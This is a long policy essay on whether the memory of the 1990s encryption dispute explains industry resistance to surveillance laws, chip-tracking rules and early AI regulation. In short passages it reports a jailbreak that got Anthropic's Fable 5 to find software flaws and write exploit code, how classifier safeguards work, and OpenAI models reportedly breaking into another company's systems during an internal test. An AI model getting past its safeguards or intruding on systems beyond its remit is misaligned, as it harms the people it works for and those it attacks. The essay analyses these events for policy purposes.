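Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows ministers to issue a "technical capability notice", a secret order that can require a company to keep or build a way to give the authorities access to data. Australia passed a similar law in December 2018. It forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", though critics called the definition vague. Foley quotes the Australian prime minister's answer to people who said such access was mathematically impossible: "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". Apple and other companies lobbied against both laws, but both passed and remain in force. Australian agencies have relied mostly on voluntary requests.

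A 2018 proposal from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, comes close to testing whether officials' technical competence reduces industry resistance. Two of the agency's senior technical officials published an essay suggesting that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation while leaving the encryption intact. They plainly knew how messaging systems worked, and they discussed the limits of their idea openly. In 2019 Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined campaigners and experts in an open letter against the proposal, arguing that users could no longer be sure whom they were talking to. If officials' ignorance had been the main obstacle, the proposal should have met less opposition. But five years after the Snowden leaks, companies may have distrusted GCHQ however well it understood the technology.

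### Britain's demand to Apple

The largest test of the British law began in early 2025. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's own devices. After receiving a notice, which is still secret, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that the withdrawal amounted to compliance.

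Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued another order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

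On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's refusal to confirm or deny the notice and stated that Apple had received it. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice was lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson replied that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to do so.

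Commercial interest explains Apple's conduct at least as well as distrust does. Apple gave up a feature in one country to avoid weakening it everywhere. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Richard Salgado, a former Google executive, told Congress in June 2025 that secret foreign orders could damage global trust in American companies and help their foreign competitors. American companies had raised much the same concern about Clipper.

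### The EU's message-scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. The European Parliament opposed scanning encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states dropped the explicit duty to scan from their own version (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). By the summer of 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

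That agreement is fragile. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warns that companies could then check messages on people's phones before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. If they fail, a temporary law still lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028.

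Companies seem to have played a different part in this dispute than in the American ones. Google, Meta, Microsoft and LinkedIn already scan unencrypted content voluntarily. Much of the pressure to protect encryption came from Parliament, which made this protection a condition for discussing compulsory searches. The retreat therefore can't be credited entirely to industry, let alone to its memories of the 1990s.

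### A wiretap law that phone companies carried out

The United States passed one lasting access law during the encryption dispute. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required phone companies to build networks that the police could tap with a court order. Congress left out email and other "information services", and excused phone companies from decrypting customers' messages unless the companies had supplied the encryption and held the means to undo it. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

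Phone companies argued with the FBI for years about the details and the cost, and the deadlines slipped, but they built the systems. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband and many internet telephone services, and a court upheld the extension the following year. So companies did accept an intrusive rule when Congress avoided the hardest technical problem and offered to share the cost. The law did both at once, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. Phone companies, unlike software companies, had also worked under close regulation for decades.

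Security experts had warned that anyone who broke into a wiretap system could use it. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the wiretap functions in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In September 2024 the press revealed that a Chinese state-backed group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone and internet companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) counts at least eight of these companies. Public reports cited in material from the Senate Commerce Committee indicate that the intruders reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

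Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, told Congress in April 2025 that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable". Schneier (2025), in *Arguing Against CALEA*, quotes his explanation that the wiretap requirements had hardly changed in thirty years, while the networks had changed so completely that breaking into them was now like breaking into any other computer system. CALEA is therefore partly an outdated rule rather than a naive one.

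Blaze's argument needs qualifying because, according to the FCC, the intruders got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which would have been dangerous even without CALEA. The law probably mattered mainly because it gave them something especially valuable to find, perhaps including the names of people under American surveillance.

The phone companies' next actions complicate the claim about naive rules. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also obliged them to secure their networks. Their trade associations asked the agency to reconsider, and in November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. It called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and cited security improvements that companies had voluntarily agreed to make. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the associations called the old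 requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive". The dissenting commissioner, Gomez (2025), thought the intrusions had shown how little incentive companies had to fix security weaknesses.

These companies had lived with a workable first rule for thirty years, and they still fought a later safety rule. The ruling may have been badly drafted, but the good start had not made them much more patient with the FCC.

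### Did later access rules come out weaker?

In the United States, CALEA's exemption for encryption survived, and the FBI never won the general power it wanted to make companies keep keys. Foley's explanation does not depend on what companies felt. The failures of earlier decades had left the FBI few practical options for regulation, so it began to dispute the technology itself. In 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray suggested that a country able to put a man on the moon could build secure access for the police. Blaze compared this to reasoning that a country able to reach the moon could put a man on the sun.

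If Foley is right, failed rules weakened later ones, but mainly by discrediting the regulator's proposals. This is close to the claim about naive rules but not the same, because a politician can drop a policy that has already failed without believing that officials are incompetent or dishonest. The explanation also fits the United States better than Britain or Australia, whose governments passed broad access laws even though many of the same companies opposed them.

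Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) looks instead at the position of firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold the data that governments want, so surveillance depends on their cooperation. Rozenshtein describes three ways they limit surveillance: insisting on proper legal process and going to court, designing products that make surveillance harder, and rallying legislators and the public. A company can do all of this without having been through the encryption fight of the 1990s. Facebook did not exist then, and Google started only in 1998, yet both supported Apple in 2016. Apple had joined the Key Recovery Alliance twenty years earlier. If bad experiences in the 1990s were the main cause of resistance, one would expect older companies to resist more than newer ones, and there is no obvious sign that they do. Newer companies may have absorbed the older ones' attitudes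 by hiring their engineers, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The same companies kept obeying most other demands. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* (2018) reports that Google received 16,823 requests from American authorities in six months, covering 33,709 accounts, and produced at least some data for about 80% of the requests. Twitter's rate was similar. A company that thought the authorities incompetent or dishonest might still comply because the law left it no choice. But companies focused their resistance on demands that would have changed their products for every customer, where the commercial cost and security risk were highest.

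People also disagree about whether weaker access rules mean less safety. The FBI regards access as a safety measure, because unreadable messages protect terrorists and child abusers. Opponents think that resisting access protected everyone else. At the June 2025 hearing on Britain's demand, Congressman Andy Biggs cited Salt Typhoon's access to wiretap systems in support, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers warn that UK’s Apple backdoor demand ‘sets a dangerous precedent’* (2025). The intrusions can't settle the dispute, because they don't show how many crimes the police could have solved with more access. But they led the American cybersecurity agency to advise senior officials in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of product that the FBI had spent years asking companies to redesign.

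## How the encryption fight is invoked against AI controls

Companies now also cite the encryption dispute in arguments about AI hardware. The clearest case is Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. Nvidia started in April 1993, the month the White House announced the Clipper chip, and spent the rest of the decade on computer graphics, so it had no obvious grudge against the officials who ran key escrow. Yet in August 2025 it published a statement that used Clipper as a warning against putting backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and kill switches (which let someone disable a device remotely) into AI chips.

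### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia pointed out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its graphics processing units (GPUs) also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a dangerous flaw would reach far beyond AI. It argued that a control built into the hardware would give hackers a single target that the chip's owner could not remove. The company compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It rejected some people's suggestion that a kill switch was no worse than the features that find or erase a lost phone, saying that those are optional software the phone's owner controls.

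The company made three charges against Clipper: researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with it, it created central points for an enemy to attack, and the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The last two match what critics said in the 1990s. The first is wrong about the best-known flaw, since Matt Blaze showed that a phone's own user could evade the government's access, not that an outsider could break in. That flaw would have made a better argument against tracking chips, because a smuggler has as much reason to defeat a location check as a criminal had to defeat Clipper.

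### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia's statement named no bill, but Congress was considering one. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*, Bill Foster, a congressman who had once designed chips, wanted regulators to make companies track chips after selling them and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A start-up lock is close to a kill switch, so Nvidia's concern had a basis.

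Foster and seven other members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill, which kept the tracking but not the lock, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check where advanced AI chips are after export. A company could inspect data centres, formally attest to the chips' location, or have the chips answer a signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

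The bill also states that it may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes this wording. A chip found in the wrong country would keep working. The company would have to tell the government only if it had credible evidence that someone had diverted the chip or tampered with the check.

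CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting more data from them, until after a feasibility study. A company could reasonably fear that location checks were only the first step.

A signal-based check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
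2. The chip signs the number with a secret key of its own and sends it back. The signature shows that this chip answered and not another machine.
3. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond comes from a chip at most 100 km away.
4. Other servers repeat the test to narrow down the area.

The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. Bends in the cables and delays from network equipment make the result less precise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an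 estimate of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the border. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

A smuggler could disconnect the chip, which would look the same as a fault or a data centre that keeps its machines offline. A skilled smuggler might extract the signing key and install it on a machine in a permitted country. Even a perfect check would miss a Chinese company that rented time on chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they should be. Someone also has to act on the results, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls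 as extremely short of resources.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

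### Is a location check like an escrowed key?

| | Clipper chip | Signal-based location check | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | Two government agencies, each with half of the phone's key | The chip itself, which signs its replies | Whoever can send the shutdown command |
| What a thief gains from it | The contents of the phone's calls | The ability to fake that chip's location | The power to stop the chip, and perhaps many others |
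| Whether the user can refuse | Yes, by buying a different phone | Only by offering other proof, such as an inspection | No |

The Clipper comparison works well against a kill switch, because the Clipper chip and a kill switch both give an outsider power over the device and so create something worth stealing. The comparison is weak against a location check, which reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. The check would still create some risks, since a company's records would show where AI data centres are, and a foreign military might want that information. Anyone who took over the system for updating chip software could do much more harm than learning a location, but that system already exists because companies need it to fix bugs.

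Nvidia has a better case on the user's freedom to refuse. Clipper was voluntary, while exporters would have to obey the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors", but it leaves out the word "optional", which Nvidia had put before "software features". Making a check compulsory takes it outside the exception Nvidia allowed, though it doesn't turn the check into a backdoor. The Action Fund also stresses that companies could add the check with a software update. That makes a faulty check easier to remove, but a later Congress could use the same method to add a lock.

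Industry groups raised more practical objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other groups wanted companies to test the technology worldwide first, said that offline data centres could not comply, and warned that American chips would become less competitive. The campaigners answered that nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it, that offline sites could comply through inspections, and that governments would allow more exports to friendly countries if they could check where the chips went.

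The feasibility objection now looks weak. According to Newsroom America, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". This does not resolve Nvidia's complaint about backdoors, because a feasible check can still be unsafe.

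### Chinese regulators, lost sales and a change of position

Nvidia had to reassure people in Beijing as well as Washington. At about the time of its statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia's statement mentions that some people suspected its chips already had kill switches, and ends by denying it. The need to reassure Beijing gave Nvidia a reason to make that denial regardless of Clipper.

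When the American government required export licences for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion in one quarter (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). A manufacturer earns the same from a chip whether or not it is later smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024.

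Nvidia had fought rules that did not require anything to be built into its chips. In January 2025 it called President Biden's new limits on chip exports a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Later that year it lobbied to remove another export measure from the defence bill. Commercial interest would lead a company to oppose such rules, but a specific fear of backdoors would not.

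On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks itself. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers prove where their chips are for government audits. Nvidia gave no start date, but the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is roughly the method the bill's supporters had proposed.

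*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The next day, House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours. At a Senate hearing two days after that, Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He had previously said there was no evidence of this.

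Nvidia's commercial position changed between August 2025 and November 2026, while the lessons of Clipper stayed the same. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, and Congress was about to act anyway. However, Nvidia had always approved of monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to, and Fleet Intelligence contains no kill switch. A company that distrusted officials might also prefer to design its own tool before they imposed one. But the checks, once optional, are now mandatory for some companies.

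### Are AI models like encryption software?

Others draw a broader lesson from the 1990s, that governments cannot control the spread of AI models any more than they could control encryption. This is right about models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them within days. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

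A copied AI model is much harder to use than a copy of PGP, which ran on a home computer. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take 18 H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes. Developing a comparable model is harder still. Bernstein wrote Snuffle in a few pages as a graduate student, but *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. Governments can therefore try to control the chips. These are physical goods, which suit export licensing, and they can't be copied like a file, although smuggling and renting weaken such controls.

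Foreign AI models are also weaker substitutes for American ones than foreign encryption products were in 1993. Any product that ran DES, foreign or American, encrypted data in the same way. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models at hacking when British and American government testers compared them in July 2026. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser component. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of success, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same results from them. The gap gave export controls something to protect, at least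 for a time, though *Sovereign by necessity?* describes it as narrowing.

Many of the strongest models also stay on their developers' computers, and customers use them over the internet. The developer can withdraw such a model within days, which nobody could have done with PGP. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide after a government order in June 2026. Like the old encryption rules, though, the order's restriction on foreigners also affected Americans. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off both. The 40-bit limit had similarly left many Americans with weak encryption.

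Perhaps the largest difference is that an AI model can carry out a crime, whereas encryption mainly protects the person who uses it and helps criminals chiefly by hiding what they say. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws, so a control on models can leave people less safe, as weak encryption did. But the case for some control is stronger than it was for encryption.

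The lesson of the 1990s encryption fight applies best to published model weights and least to chips. A legislator who applied it to all of AI would therefore misjudge how the technology spreads, and could write a technically naive rule or reject a workable one.

### Does the memory cause resistance?

Nvidia's record suggests that it used Clipper as an argument but would have resisted anyway. It fought export rules before it mentioned Clipper, and accepted location checks once resisting them had become less useful. But Nvidia is only one company, and a particularly exposed one. Engineers elsewhere may sincerely fear backdoors because of what they learned about the 1990s, and some at Nvidia probably do.

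An old failure could weaken new rules even if nobody in the industry still distrusted the officials responsible, because opponents can borrow it as an argument. Clipper gave Nvidia a well-known example of a government putting a bad idea into a chip, which is more persuasive than a complaint about lost sales. So far, its effect on the Chip Security Act looks modest and possibly helpful. The drafters disclaimed kill switches and let companies choose inspections, though we don't know whether they did so because of Clipper, and the bill still came close to passing.

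Several kinds of evidence would help show whether the memory of the encryption fight caused companies to oppose chip tracking or only gave them an argument against it. Chip companies that sell almost nothing to China have little to lose from tracking, so their opposition would suggest a real fear of backdoors. Companies with that fear should also drop their objections when a rule lets them use inspections instead of changing the chip. The best evidence would be internal messages from before August 2025. The memory probably influenced Nvidia's decision if its engineers were already citing Clipper when they first assessed location checks, and probably did not if Clipper first came up in a public relations draft.

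## The first AI rules and how companies responded

Nvidia's example of a government misunderstanding a chip was thirty years old, but companies that build AI models can cite more recent ones, since critics have accused most early AI rules of misjudging the technology. The main American disputes concerned compute thresholds, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the federal government's measures of June 2026.

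### Compute thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has built them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department, describe how they protected the weights, and report the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce its dangers, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Neither rule required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

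Engineers estimate the computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the American threshold.

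| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Above which threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1 × 10²⁶ | Both |

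The thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable. This is broadly true of models built the same way at the same time, but DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published, although it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek achieved much of this reduction by using only a small part of the model for each token.

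Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, further weakens the link between training computation and ability. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even if much of its ability comes from a larger model that may have needed a hundred times as many. The AI Act's preamble says that computation used to generate artificial training data counts towards the total, which closes part of the gap.

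Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many operations. It may then do much better at mathematics or programming, but the computation used to train it stays the same. OpenAI released its first model built around this idea in September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, so in this respect the threshold looks more outdated than naive.

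Tech Policy Press, an online publication, adds that developers can plan their training to stay just under a compute threshold. It still supports using compute to decide which models to examine, because companies can measure it and know the amount before training starts, and because reaching the threshold requires expensive hardware. Officials would then test the models above the threshold and update the criteria as the technology changes.

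The drafters seem to have intended the compute threshold as a first filter. Biden's order set it a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, where a small model might be dangerous. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it as posing such a risk or change the threshold itself. Used this way, the threshold was not obviously naive, though it would have been if officials had treated it as a measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that governments were relying on compute thresholds too heavily and would probably fail to reduce the risks.

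Companies objected little to the American threshold. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, so reporting the results added little work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Europe, more than 150 executives signed an open letter against the draft AI Act in June 2023, months before negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so it cannot have caused their opposition. Most of the large American developers later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, although Meta refused.

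### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. As amended, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

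The most serious technical complaint was about open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down other people's copies or stop anyone from retraining them to do something dangerous. The early drafts could be read as requiring developers to do both. Such a rule would have been naive in the same way as the rule that made Bernstein responsible for who downloaded his program.

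Wiener changed the bill several times before the legislature passed it in August:

| Issue | Early drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Seemed to cover copies held by other people | Only copies the developer controls |
| Modified models | The original developer remained responsible | Anyone who spent over $10 million on extensive retraining became responsible |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance", with a risk of perjury charges for false statements | Reasonable care, with no perjury provision |
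| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Mostly only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new state agency | No new agency, but a board to oversee the rules |

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, backed the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. OpenAI said rules on national security should come from the federal government. Meta had particular reason to object because it published its models' weights, and under the final bill, developers were still expected to take reasonable care over what others might do with modified copies.

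Fixing the errors won over Anthropic, but the amendments also made the bill cheaper to comply with. Anthropic may have cared about the errors and its rivals about the remaining costs, or Anthropic may have been more sympathetic to regulation from the start. Distrust of California is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's position, because the state had not regulated frontier models before.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This criticism of the compute threshold was an argument for covering more models, which the companies that lobbied him had not asked for.

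### The voluntary framework

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. Under the order, a developer could have asked whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", then given officials and "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would have set the threshold using classified tests of models' capabilities. This threshold would have avoided the main weakness of one based on compute, but outsiders could not have checked it. The draft stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

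The White House called off the signing ceremony three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to pass on some people's fear that a voluntary system would become a licensing system. Fortune (2026) reports that technology billionaires had lobbied Trump not to sign. No federal licensing rule existed, and the draft expressly ruled one out, so their opposition looks more like a general dislike of regulation, or a commercial interest in releasing models quickly, than a reaction to a past error. The fear that the voluntary system would lead to licensing may still have been justified.

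Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, with a shorter early-access period of 30 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the delay and the softer wording as further evidence of technology executives' influence. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the design is workable but wants it to be mandatory.

Officials finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, could see the details, according to an article featuring the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

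The framework has at least two technical gaps. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models such as Kimi K3. An industry consultant told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for dealing with Kimi K3, since it depends on developers' cooperation. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that governments have concentrated on the terms of public release and neglected how companies run their models. A review before release would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into another company's systems during an internal test in July 2026.

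### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

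The dispute was over the severity of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful ability, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a range of them.

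Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested on the exploit task had completed it, including one of its own small models and a Chinese open model.

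If that is right, and the government acted because it thought Fable 5 gave attackers something new, officials misjudged the technology. The comparison is fairly strong evidence, though it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. The company also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published the order or its technical case for it.

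Export law was also poorly suited to the job. Rozenshtein explains that a model's weights are the clearest thing to control, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on the weights would mainly have shut out foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem. Export rules have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. Access to a model may not count as an export either, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that all software has flaws and that the order took a useful tool away from the people who repair them.

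The government's defenders also have a reasonable case. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the secrecy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that this was a disputed safety measure and that the government used export control, the wrong tool for it, because no other legal tool was immediately available. Officials may have known that export control was a clumsy tool and used it anyway.

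The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that his department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If the order was meant to make Anthropic strengthen its safeguards, it worked within three weeks, but if it was meant to keep a dangerous new ability from foreigners, it probably failed, because they could get the same help from other models.

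Anthropic had another reason for distrust. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the export order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. In an EFF article, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. Better technical knowledge among officials would not remove the fear that they are acting in bad faith to punish an enemy.

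Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that blocking a careful process would lead to panicked rules later. The events of June seem to support this, and would reverse the usual claim that badly made rules cause industry resistance. But Trump signed the order only 12 days late, and officials took another two months to finish the framework, so it would not have been ready by 12 June even without the calls to the White House.

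### Executives ask for formal rules

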